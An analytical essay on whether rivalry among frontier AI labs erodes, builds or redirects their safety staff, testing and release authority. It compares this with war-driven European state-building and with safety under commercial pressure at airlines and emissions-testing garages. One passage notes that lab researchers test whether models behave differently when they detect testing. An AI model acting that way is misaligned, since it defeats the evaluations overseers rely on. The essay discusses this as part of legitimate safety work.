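# Competitive pressure and investment in safety capacity at AI labs

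## What safety capacity is and how rivalry could affect it

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Frontier developers compete for customers, researchers, investors' money and the standing that comes from having the strongest model. They also have to look for dangers in their models, such as the ability to help someone break into a hospital's network, and decide what to do about any they find. Outsiders can help with this work, but the company holds the model until release and decides whether to release it.

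Many people who write about AI risk expect competition to damage safety work because a lab in a hurry will skimp on it. The history of European states gives some reason to doubt this. According to the bellicist theory, preparing for and fighting wars made those states build lasting institutions for taxation and administration that they might never have built in peacetime. Whether rivalry among AI companies could have a similar effect depends partly on what counts as an institution for safety.

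### The parts of safety capacity

Safety capacity means the staff, evaluation processes, authority and administration that let a lab find, judge and limit dangers from its models. The staff include researchers who test whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and engineers who build filters to block requests for help with weapons. When these people leave, the lab loses much of their knowledge.

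Evaluation processes are the routines a lab uses to test a model, especially before release. The UK's AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in late 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Outside tests still draw on the lab's own capacity, because its staff have to give the testers access early enough, read the findings, and get changes made if the findings are bad.

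Safety capacity also includes internal administration, which covers the boards that review evidence before a release, the team that responds when something goes wrong, the authority to delay a launch, and the rules that settle how much computing power safety researchers get. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, while organisations that want Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical work have to apply through a verification programme. The PYMNTS article *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that OpenAI likewise limited its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers. Arrangements like these need an office that reviews applications and can reject paying customers. Without such an office, a lab with excellent researchers could find a danger and still release the model.

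Spending is a poor measure of safety capacity. A lab can double its safety budget and gain little if the new staff have no say over releases, and a small team that can block a release may achieve more than a large team that can't.

Published policy is also a poor measure of safety capacity. Organisations often keep a formal structure, such as a committee or a written commitment, that does not govern the work it is meant to cover. Sociologists call this decoupling. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites a July 2024 *Washington Post* report in which OpenAI employees said that the company's promise to make its AI safe had "failed" its first test. Even when labs follow their rules, the rules may not work. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds limited evidence on how effective these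 are over the long term.

Safe outcomes are the most tempting proxy for safety capacity, and probably the most misleading. A careless lab can go years without a disaster through luck. Incident counts could even rank a careful lab last, because it may report more incidents than its rivals if it has people who look for them.

### Competitive pressure, and how close the race is

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has proposed defining competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises with a little more effort, or falls with a little less, when its rivals' effort stays fixed. If *p* is the developer's probability of winning and *e* is its effort, competitive pressure is the slope of *p* against *e*. This is more exact than the usual meaning of "competition", which is only that several companies want the same thing.

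Under this definition, a lab gains most from extra effort when the race is close. If *p* follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the slope is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). That product is 0.25 for a lab with an even chance of winning and 0.0475 for a lab with either a 95% or a 5% chance, so the first lab gains about five times as much from a little more effort. Another month of tests therefore makes little difference to a developer far ahead, which will probably win anyway, or to one far behind, which will probably lose anyway. If a lottery picked the winner, the slope would be zero for every lab, however many entered. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) reports a related result for rival states, in which a weak laggard leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up with the leader.

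One indication of where AI labs sit on this curve is how long each leading model stays ahead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Those models led for a median of about seven weeks.

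The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead changed hands 17 times, but some of those changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 replaced it in December and led for 98 days, so by Epoch's dates OpenAI led for 194 days without a break. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 led back to back for another 119 days. The website Globaia, working from Epoch's data, counts 12 times that the record has passed from one lab to another since March 2023. Globaia's count is a secondary tally, but it is closer to what a rival's management would worry about.

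Epoch also treats any gain as a new lead, even one within the margin of error. The gaps are small. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appeared in June 2026, it scored 161.00 against 161.29 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, and the uncertainty on each score ran from about 158 to 169 or more. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that later in the year OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stood at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured in human working time.

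By November the newest models from the same two companies, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index together (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). On a second index, the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked just behind Fable 5.2 and ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

The leading labs are close together, and in the logistic model extra effort changes a lab's chance of winning most when competitors are close. Applying this to the leading labs is reasonable, but it also assumes that extra effort improves a lab's rank, which no leaderboard measures. A lab may also care more about its share of business customers than about a benchmark average, and how strongly it responds will depend on the size of the prize. Still, if competitive pressure affects safety capacity at all,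 the frontier labs of 2024 to 2026 are a sensible place to look for the effect.

### Who bears the cost

A steep slope gives a lab a reason to put more into winning, but it does not explain why the lab would cut back on safety to do so. Carmakers, for example, compete hard, and some of them do so partly by advertising their crash tests.

Part of the explanation is that many AI harms are externalities, meaning that they fall on people other than those who cause them. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim was never a party to the sale of the system. If a faulty model harmed only its buyers, they would have reason to pay for a safer one, and competition would reward the lab that supplied it. The report adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse,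 delayed or hard to trace to their source.

Rivalry can be harmful even when the risks a lab takes don't fall on outsiders. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins, and bidders waste money in proportion to the prize. Similarly, a lab's management can accept a greater risk to its own company to stay in the contest. The labs also impose an externality on each other, since whatever raises one lab's chance of winning lowers another's, and together they put more into winning than they would if they could reach an agreement.

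*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into discounting, a hazard externality and a contest part. A lab with no rivals would still be impatient for returns (discounting) and could still ignore the harm it might do to the public (the hazard externality). Only the contest part requires a competitor, so evidence that a lab made a reckless decision does not by itself show that rivalry caused it.

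### Three hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is that competition erodes safety capacity by shifting effort to speed. The *International AI Safety Report* says that delaying a release for more tests risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In a theoretical model from the University of Chicago, each firm gives a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety as more firms enter, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* states flatly that competition is driving a race to the bottom. Safety work that contributes nothing to performance is the most exposed to cuts. A lab in a hurry has no reason to cut the work that stops its model from deleting a customer's files, because customers would leave.

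The building hypothesis holds that the same pressure has the opposite result, because rivals force one another to become competent. Dafoe made a similar argument about technology in general in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He said that once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others must adopt it too or lose their resources to that group. By the same reasoning, competition would spread good evaluation teams, but only if such teams give a lab an advantage. They might, because a bank or a hospital may refuse to buy from a lab that cannot show how it tests its models, and a lab that cannot control its own systems will waste time and money on accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which takes the danger of competition seriously, grants that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome, and that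 the effects have to be established in each setting.

The third possibility is redirection, in which the amount of safety work may rise or fall but its content shifts towards whatever the competition rewards. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date, and notes that most contests are a mixture. If arriving first wins, slow tests are the obvious thing to cut. If performance wins, labs will fund the safety research that also makes a model more dependable. Labs are plainly competing partly on cost at present. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale at the same reduced price of $8 per million input tokens (a token is a fragment of a word) and $40 per million output tokens. In a price war, a lab would scrutinise every safeguard that uses computing power on each customer request.

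The hypotheses make different predictions for each part of safety capacity.

| | Staff | Testing time | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Erosion** | Safety teams shrink as a share of the company; people leave or move to product work | Tests get shorter, most of all when a rival is about to release | Reviewers lose the power to delay; safety researchers wait for computing power |
| **Building** | Labs bid for safety specialists as they bid for other scarce talent | Tests get more thorough, and laggards copy the leader's methods | Review boards and incident teams gain permanent staff and real authority |
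| **Redirection** | Teams grow where their work helps to sell or run the product, and stay thin elsewhere | Tests multiply for faults that customers notice; tests for harm to third parties lag | Customer vetting and incident response grow; the authority to stop a profitable release does not |

Total headcount is a bad test, since a fast-growing company will probably employ more safety staff whether rivalry builds, erodes or redirects safety capacity. The share of staff working on safety is more informative, and the most informative evidence is who can delay a release and whether they ever do. Building and erosion imply opposite findings there. Building and redirection are harder to tell apart, because customer vetting like that for Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Cyber fits both. Vetting limits misuse, and it also lets the company sell a capability that it might otherwise have to withhold.

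More than one of the hypotheses may be true. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) notes that economists have found an inverted-U relation between competition and innovation, in which competition stimulates effort under some conditions and reduces the incentive for it under others. If safety capacity behaved like innovation, moderate rivalry would build it and intense rivalry would wear it down. That is a large assumption, and the same paper describes the direct evidence on AI races and safety as limited.

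### Why causes are hard to separate

If a lab doubles the length of its pre-release tests around the time a competitor overtakes it, rivalry may not be the cause. The lab may have had a frightening incident, or its lawyers may have read a new statute. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) allows that labs may have a profit motive to develop safe AI if the market demands it or they fear costly regulation. An outside observer would see much the same behaviour in either case.

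Public alarm has risen along with the rivalry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back international work on the tools for pacing. A lab that expands its safety teams after that could be responding to its critics, its own staff, or a rival's recent public promise.

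Rapid growth is the biggest difficulty in using numbers to measure safety capacity. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. When a company grows that fast, almost everything in it gets bigger. Its safety budget could grow twentyfold over those years and still fall sharply as a share of the company's spending.

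Comparing OpenAI during its 352 days as the sole leader with OpenAI afterwards would not isolate the effect of rivalry on safety capacity, because its spending on computing has been tripling every year and laws and public opinion have changed as well. There is also no control group, because every frontier developer faces the same competition at the same time.

Even with better data, statistical controls would not fully isolate the effect of competition, because some of the other causes are partly effects of rivalry. For example, a hurried release can lead to an incident that angers the public and prompts a law that makes the lab hire more evaluators. Controlling for incidents and laws would therefore remove some of competition's effect. Analysts can still look for more modest evidence, such as whether tests got shorter in the weeks before a rival's launch, whether the safety work that customers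 care about grew faster than the rest, and what reasons decision-makers gave at the time. But those people have their own interests, and a departing employee and a company spokesman will seldom describe the same decision in the same way.

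## War and the growth of European administration

The bellicist theory goes back to German scholars of the early twentieth century, above all the historian Otto Hintze. In a 1906 lecture, he complained that his colleagues explained the form of a state by the class struggle within it and overlooked the struggle between states. Prussia had open borders and strong neighbours, so its rulers kept a large standing army and governed through officials whose first job was to supply it. The sea protected England, so on Hintze's account it could leave local government to country gentlemen.

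The American sociologist Charles Tilly turned this contrast into a general account of how European states acquired state capacity, the ability to tax, administer and carry out decisions. His slogan was "war made the state, and the state made war". *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) compares rulers with racketeers, who charge people for protection against dangers that the racketeers partly create. The comparison illustrates that nobody in Tilly's account is trying to build good government.

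### From threat to tax office

Nearly every European ruler had armed rivals. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, report that great powers were at war with each other in 95% of the years between 1500 and 1700.

War was also getting more expensive. Cannon could destroy a medieval wall in hours, even one that had survived a year's siege, so Italian engineers designed brick-faced earthworks that could withstand cannon fire but were very expensive to build. Soldiers with firearms needed training, so rulers began to keep them in garrisons and drill them all year round. European governments regularly spent 80% or more of their money on the military.

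A ruler who needed money quickly could plunder, sell land or seize the wealth of merchants, but those sources ran out. In the long run he needed willing lenders and yearly taxes. After losing Milan in 1522, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5% interest. By Louis XIV's death in 1715, war borrowing had brought the French debt to about 3 billion francs, or eighteen years of royal revenue.

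Regular taxes need officials to find out what people own or sell, collect the money, record it and pursue those who don't pay. Taxing also brought rulers into conflict with local lords, who had their own soldiers. The Tudors broke up the private armies of the great English families, and Louis XIII of France destroyed the castles of lords who had rebelled against him. Tilly claims that tax agencies, police forces, courts, exchequers and account keepers developed as by-products of paying for armies.

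Ordinary people resisted, and where they resisted vigorously, the authorities made concessions, such as guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal. Those concessions limited what later rulers could do.

The new taxes remained after the wars ended. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their king to live off his own property and to tax them only for war. Later, wartime revenue and spending set a floor below which peacetime levels seldom fell (economists call this a ratchet effect). During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income.

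In the final step of Tilly's theory, rulers who could not pay for armies lost some or all of their territory, so the surviving states were those that could raise money. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), his fullest statement of the theory, Tilly put the number of political units in Europe at about 200 in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) describes the internal change in Tilly's account as a shift from indirect rule, in which local elites governed for the king, to direct rule by the king's own officials. Most of that shift came after the French Revolution, so even in Tilly's version the process took three centuries.

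A large administration was not necessarily a strong one. Tilly's rule of thumb was that costlier activities left bigger organisations behind, so an administration's size partly reflects how hard its work was. Prussia, with few people and large neighbours, needed an immense bureaucracy to field an army comparable to theirs. Holland needed only a small fiscal staff to collect high taxes from its rich trading economy. Portugal failed to keep rival spice merchants out of the Mediterranean despite building a massive structure to do so.

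Tilly admitted that his 1985 essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". Some of the best evidence since then concerns England, which Hintze thought had escaped the process.

### The British excise, 1690 to the 1780s

Brewer (1989) argued in *The Sinews of Power* that eighteenth-century Britain had a formidable state apparatus for taxing, borrowing and fighting. Historians had long described it as a weak state run by amateurs. Of its institutions, Brewer admired the excise most.

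The excise was a tax on goods such as beer, malt, soap, candles, leather and tea. Officers collected most of it from the maker or the dealer, and the work could involve difficult measurements, such as how much ale was in a half-empty cask. The Grub Street Project's catalogue entry for *The Royal gauger*, an officers' manual of the period, lists rules for measuring cisterns, coppers and casks with pen and sliding rule. The manual's second part explained how to get a job in the excise and reproduced the certificates, petitions and oaths applicants needed.

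Applicants also had to pass an examination. The University of Warwick's *Alcohol and the Fiscal Military State*, a teaching handout, adds that officers owed their loyalty to the Crown rather than to a region, and that by 1770 the service divided the country into 53 "collections". "Footwalkers" and "outriders" did most of the measuring and collecting. They regularly visited breweries and shops, worked out the duty and left a voucher for the amount, and a supervisor spot-checked their work (this detail comes from Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, so it deserves some caution).

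Paperwork also went up the hierarchy. Hull History Centre's archive entry *An account of the Number of Commissioners Collectors Supervisors Examiners Clerks* describes a document listing the number of staff in each grade, the yield of each duty, the gross and net totals, and the cost of management. A minister could use such a document to see how much the candle duty raised and how much the service cost to run. English pay lists survive from 1705 to 1835, according to The National Archives' *How to look for records of... Excise and Inland Revenue officers*.

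Britain had 2,500 revenue officers of all kinds in 1690 and more than 8,000 in the eighteenth century, according to the military-history site Weapons and Warfare, which puts total government employment at 12,000 in 1720. If the excise employed a third of government officials by 1725, as stated in the University of Warwick handout, it would have had roughly 4,000 employees. By 1783 Britain had more customs and excise collectors than Anglican clergymen. Customs and excise raised about the same amount of money around 1700, but by the late 1700s the excise raised more than twice as much.

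Sound administration helped states fight wars by letting them borrow more. Suppose a new duty yields £50,000 a year, about the cost of building a 74-gun warship in 1780. If the navy spends the money as it arrives, it gets one ship a year. If lenders accept 5% interest, the same £50,000 pays the interest on £1 million, which buys twenty ships at once. At the 12.5% that Francis I paid, it supports only £400,000, or eight ships. The difference of twelve ships comes from lenders' confidence that the duty will come in every year, and examined officers, spot-checks and proper accounts gave them that confidence.

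Britain paid for its wars in this way. Lawrence Stone, reviewing Brewer's book in The New York Review of Books in 1990, cited an estimate that loans covered up to 75% of the cost of war between 1702 and 1783. The excise did not shrink when peace came because the government still needed the revenue to service its debt. Between 1750 and 1820, interest and repayments took about half of its net peacetime spending.

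France fought in the same wars, mostly against Britain, and had about twice Britain's national output. Its government kept provinces and interest groups loyal by exempting them from taxes. It covered the shortfall by taking out expensive short-term loans and selling hereditary offices, many of which also carried tax exemptions. Each sale raised cash for the current war but added a salary to the government's later expenses. War increased the number of French officials too, but Stone thinks that paying for it this way eventually destroyed the monarchy.

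Parts of the British state didn't improve much either. *Policing the Ports* (2018) cites the historian Patrick O'Brien's finding that smugglers easily bribed customs officers. O'Brien saw no evidence that the government caught a larger share of taxable imports until the navy and the militia began to help after 1793. In 1733 the prime minister, Robert Walpole, tried to stop the fraud by moving wine and tobacco from the customs to the excise, which was the better office, but a great public outcry made him withdraw the plan.

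Brewer's picture of the excise needs some correction. Stone cites Duncombe Park, the enormous country house that the first two Receivers-General of the Excise built, as a reason to doubt how honest the service was. Much of the revenue also came through the ports rather than from officers riding around the counties. Excisemen taxed imports from the beginning, and taxes on traded goods account for more than half of the increase in customs and excise revenue between 1689 and the early nineteenth century. Tilly had noted that trade is cheap to tax, so part of Britain's success may be due more to its commerce than to its administrators.

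### Tests on battles, taxes and borders

Evidence from one country can't show that war generally builds states. The theory also doesn't explain why constant fighting in medieval Europe failed to produce capable governments. Gennaioli and Voth try to explain why war had this effect only after 1500, and only in some countries.

In their model, two rulers each decide how much to invest in centralising taxes, knowing that they may go to war and that the winner will take the loser's revenue. The important quantity is how much a ruler's chance of winning rises with extra revenue. Dafoe uses much the same slope to define competitive pressure.

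In a hypothetical example, the two rulers' revenues add up to 200. In peace, one more unit of revenue is worth 1 to the ruler who raises it. In war, he keeps the unit only if he wins, but it also improves his chance of winning the whole 200. If his chance is 50% and the extra unit raises it by 0.1 percentage points, the unit is worth 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 to him, so the threat of war makes tax reform less attractive than in peacetime.

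If an extra unit instead adds 0.3 points, a ruler with an 80% chance of winning values it at 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so he builds. His rival, with a 20% chance, values it at 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and cuts back. The effect must be larger, say 0.5 points, for the weaker ruler to gain from building too, since the unit is then worth 1.2 to him.

The model has the same three outcomes. When money hardly affects who wins, war holds back state-building everywhere. When money matters somewhat, internally cohesive states invest and divided states give up, because a ruler with powerful local lords has to buy them off or fight them before he can tax their districts. When money matters a great deal, all states invest.

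Gennaioli and Voth collected 374 European battles from 1500 to 1800. Before 1650 the richer side won less than half the time, and a bigger advantage in revenue did not help. After 1650 the richer side won more often and was up to three times as likely to win as the poorer side. Over the whole period, an increase of one standard deviation in the log of the revenue ratio raised the richer side's chance of winning from about 54.5% to 62.8%.

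They measure taxation as revenue per head divided by an urban worker's daily wage. On that measure, taxes in England rose from 1.5 days' wages in 1500 to 15.5 by 1780, while in the Ottoman Empire they fell from 1.7 to 1.5. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and a twentieth of it in 1780. Salaried Prussian officials more than doubled Silesia's tax revenue after Prussia seized the province from Austria in 1740. In Poland, tax reform failed because every member of the assembly of nobles had to agree to it. Cohesive and divided states diverged much as the model predicts.

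| | Cohesive states | Divided states |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that taxation fell from one 50-year period to the next, before 1650 | 0% | 12.5% |
| The same, after 1650 | 12.5% | 33% |
| Growth in taxation where neighbours fought often, before 1650 (standard deviations from the average) | −0.65 | −0.57 |
| The same, after 1650 | +0.11 | −0.49 |

Before 1650, then, both kinds of state fell behind when there was a lot of war nearby. Afterwards only the divided ones did.

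The samples are small. The regression that estimates how much money mattered uses only 38 battles from before 1650 and 215 from after, and the tax regressions use 53 observations. The estimate for the later period is larger, but it is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and a difference between two such imprecise estimates could easily be noise. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the correlations fit the theory, not identifying a cause.

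They make one attempt to deal with reverse causation, since a well-funded ruler may start more wars. They use wars among a country's neighbours to predict its own wars, and find that the effect on taxation gets larger. This works only if a neighbour's war affects taxes solely through the risk of fighting, but a war next door can also damage trade.

Cederman and colleagues test another part of the theory, that war made states bigger. They matched 346 interstate wars to maps of European borders at five-year intervals from 1490 to 1790. Their measure of concentration, the probability that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state, rose from 0.09 to 0.23.

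That is a better measure than the number of states, which depends on what counts as a state. Duck of Minerva's *Recentering the Catholic Church in European State Transformation* gives as many as 500 states for 1500, while Tilly gives 200. The border data show 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, so most of the tiny ones still existed around the start of the French Revolution.

Cederman and colleagues also separated each state's territorial gains in war from its gains in peace. Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war. The Habsburgs gained their early territories largely by marriage and the later ones, in the south-east, by driving back the Ottomans. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than by fighting. Across all pairs of states, larger states took much more territory from smaller ones in wartime than in peace, and states that had already gained land through war went on to gain more.

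The evidence on losers is weaker. Past losses in war do not reliably predict further losses in the analysis of whole countries, although they do in the analysis of pairs of opponents. The states that disappeared in wartime were mostly small, which is consistent with the theory. Large states disappeared more often than small ones overall, but that count includes peacetime, when a dynastic union could absorb a large kingdom.

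The border study's evidence all concerns territory, and a king can gain land without improving his administration. The study therefore supports only the last step of Tilly's sequence, and the evidence on tax administration comes from Gennaioli and Voth. Together they make a fairly good case that war helped to build states in Europe after about 1650, but they don't show that it was the main cause.

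### Wars that built little

Most Latin American states remained weak in the nineteenth century, despite having armies, disputed borders and ambitious generals. The sociologist Miguel Centeno argued in *Blood and Debt* (2002) that the region's wars did little to strengthen its states because they were mostly limited in their aims and in the number of people they mobilised, and because governments paid for them with foreign loans and customs duties instead of taxing landowners. Most of those governments also had little administration to build on, and they depended on divided elites who did not want to pay for more.

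This argument is partly about the scale of war, and Argentina makes it harder to defend Tilly by saying that bigger wars would have built stronger states. *Paying for War and Building States* examines the country after the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–70), a costly war against Paraguay fought under conditions close to those of early modern Europe. Argentina owed money to British merchants, who pleaded for an overhaul of the tax system. The ranchers in the ruling coalition were debtors, and they refused. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament had voted for the taxes that paid the lenders.

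Schenoni's *Bringing War Back In* defends the bellicist theory, which holds that war builds states, by examining the aftermath of defeat. When both the winner and the loser survive, war has contradictory effects on state-building, and Schenoni finds that defeated states recover only when they face a new external threat. Many of the losers in early modern Europe disappeared, so studying only the survivors would lead us to overestimate how often war strengthened states.

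Jeffrey Herbst, in *States and Power in Africa* (2000), explained weak African states largely by geography. Much of the continent was sparsely populated, so land was plentiful and rulers had little reason to fight for territory or to pay for governing remote areas. After independence, other governments recognised the colonial borders, and a state could survive without controlling its own countryside. Cederman and colleagues cite research which found that African wars did produce states able to raise revenue, but that these were "special-interest states" with high levels of internal conflict.

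How a government pays for a war may matter more than the war's size. Didac Queralt, a political scientist, compared wars financed by taxes with wars financed by foreign loans, using conflicts around the world since 1816. Tax-financed wars left states better able to tax in the long run. Loan-financed wars did not have this effect if the borrower defaulted and the lenders eventually forgave the debt, because the government had never needed to find out who owned what. International lending boomed in the nineteenth century, when many of the new states were fighting their first wars.

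Britain is a useful check on Queralt's finding because it borrowed heavily and many of its creditors were Dutch. It kept paying them, and needed the excise to do so. Foreign loans did not prevent Britain from building a tax administration, because default wasn't an easy option.

Tilly had seen a military version of the same problem. He thought that states given weapons and training by a superpower would end up with armies that nobody at home could restrain, because their rulers had never had to bargain with taxpayers for the money.

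### Trade and the Church

Two of the main rivals to the bellicist theory start from trade and from the Catholic Church. Broadstreet's *How War Made the State* is therefore wrong, or at least out of date, when it says that the theory "remains uncontested in Europe".

Hendrik Spruyt, in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), begins with the growth of trade in the late Middle Ages, which created towns with money and new political interests. In France the towns sided with the king against the nobles, in northern Germany they formed leagues such as the Hansa, and in Italy they became states themselves. Kingdoms eventually prevailed partly because they could standardise weights and coinage and make agreements that bound their subjects, which a league of towns could not do. Spruyt accepts that war mattered, but he objects to treating it as a contest that eliminated weak states, since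 they often survived by joining alliances or making bargains.

Anna Grzymala-Busse's *Sacred Foundations* (2023) traces European administration further back, to the medieval Church, which had courts, written records and tax collectors long before most kings did. Rulers copied its methods and employed its clergy. Popes also worked to keep the Holy Roman Empire divided, which helps to explain why Europe had so many competing states. *New Perspectives on State Formation*, a review essay, notes that another recent book, by Møller and Doucette, also places the foundations of the modern state in the Middle Ages.

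These theories explain where the tools of government came from better than they explain why administration grew when it did. The Church had been showing kings how to keep accounts for centuries before English taxes rose tenfold, and trade was also long established by 1650. Cederman and colleagues conclude that most of the rival theories complement the bellicist one. That seems right for the growth of tax offices, although it still means that war explains only part of that growth, because a ruler who already had literate clerks and rich towns could respond to a military threat in ways that other rulers could not.

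### When threat built capacity

*Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* collects the conditions scholars have attached to the theory. Rivalry builds states if the state already has a fair amount of capacity, if losing territory would cost more than defending it, if social cohesion or inclusive institutions get people to pool their resources, and if money can decide a war. Queralt's work adds that the government must have no easier source of money, or at least must have to repay what it gets from one.

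Britain after 1690 met all of these conditions, so its success can't show which were necessary. The comparison with France is more informative. Both countries faced dangerous enemies when winning wars depended on money, and both already had substantial administrations. They differed in the domestic bargain. British taxes had Parliament's approval and the rich paid a land tax, while the French crown secured loyalty by granting tax exemptions. The same British government ran both the excise and the customs during the same wars, so the contrast between them suggests that even a favourable bargain didn't reach every office.

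The threat of war also strengthened administration slowly. England's increase in taxation took 280 years, and during the first half of that period richer states had no visible advantage in battle. A ruler who judged tax reform by whether it would help him win his next campaign would often have been right to neglect it.

The administrative capacity that war produced was for raising revenue and using force. The British government spent between half and three quarters of its revenue on war in the eighteenth century, and it used its armies to crush resistance in Ireland and Scotland as well as to fight France. England had an unusually generous system of poor relief, which supported about a million people around 1810, but local government raised and distributed that money, according to The New York Review of Books. In Tilly's account, rulers conceded courts of appeal and representative assemblies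 in response to resistance from the people paying for the wars, not out of concern for their subjects' safety.

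## Safety and management under commercial rivalry in other industries

Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals can kill people when they are badly run, and many of them compete for business. Economists have studied whether commercial pressure makes such organisations more or less careful, and the answer varies by industry. Most of these studies count accidents, deaths or rule-breaking, which are only indirect signs of safety capacity.

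### Profits and accidents at airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, asked whether airlines have more accidents when they earn less, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's number of accidents in a year with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses) the year before. An accident was an event that caused a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, so Rose used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events.

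She used the previous year's margin because a crash can cause a loss in the same year, and that loss could then have looked like the cause of the crash. She also controlled for each airline's average flight length, accumulated experience and share of international flights, and for whether it flew in Alaska, where accident rates were about three and a half times as high.

A 7.6-percentage-point rise in profit margin, or one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects some airlines having managers who were good at both making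 money and avoiding accidents.

Most of the effect seems to come from the smaller airlines. Among the fifteen smallest, one of Rose's estimates implies that the same rise in margin went with about a fifth fewer accidents. She found no clear effect among the six largest. This difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it is much clearer in the 1981–1986 data on incidents (hazardous events that stop short of an accident), where one extra percentage point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. Careful airlines may report more of their incidents, which is a reason to give the accident data more weight. To explain the difference, Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can raise money more easily in a bad year.

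Rose measured profit rather than rivalry, and an airline can lose money in a recession without facing new competitors. Rivalry also increased greatly during the period she studied, because the US government deregulated the industry in 1978. Her year-by-year estimates show no rise in accident risk afterwards, but this is only a rough test, since improvements in aircraft and air traffic control could have hidden some harm.

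A later study found a more complicated link between profits and safety. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University (BYU), examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, he found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident, so airlines close to their target were the most dangerous. One possible reason is that a manager who is slightly short of a target can reach it by postponing training or maintenance, but can't close a large gap that way. Rose's model could not have detected this pattern because it gives each additional point of margin the same proportional effect on accidents.

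### Customers who wanted a lenient inspector

Airline passengers want their airline to be safe, but people who take an old car for an emissions test mostly want it to pass, and the pollution falls on others. In New York State, private garages do these tests at a state-set price of about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million computer-based vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. On average, each garage had 1.6 other testing garages within 0.2 miles, roughly two city blocks. Garages had good reason to please their customers, since failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the following year. The owner of a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee could expect to spend more than $2,200 a year on service and repairs, far more than the price of a test.

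Overall, 93% of the cars passed. After allowing for make, model, age, mileage and area, each additional garage nearby raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, each additional garage led to a pass for about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor probably had about three times the average effect.

Areas with many garages might have higher pass rates for reasons other than competition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should have no effect. Some garages test only the vehicles of their own organisation, such as a police department or a power company, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates were no higher when there were more garages nearby. Competition also did not affect the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

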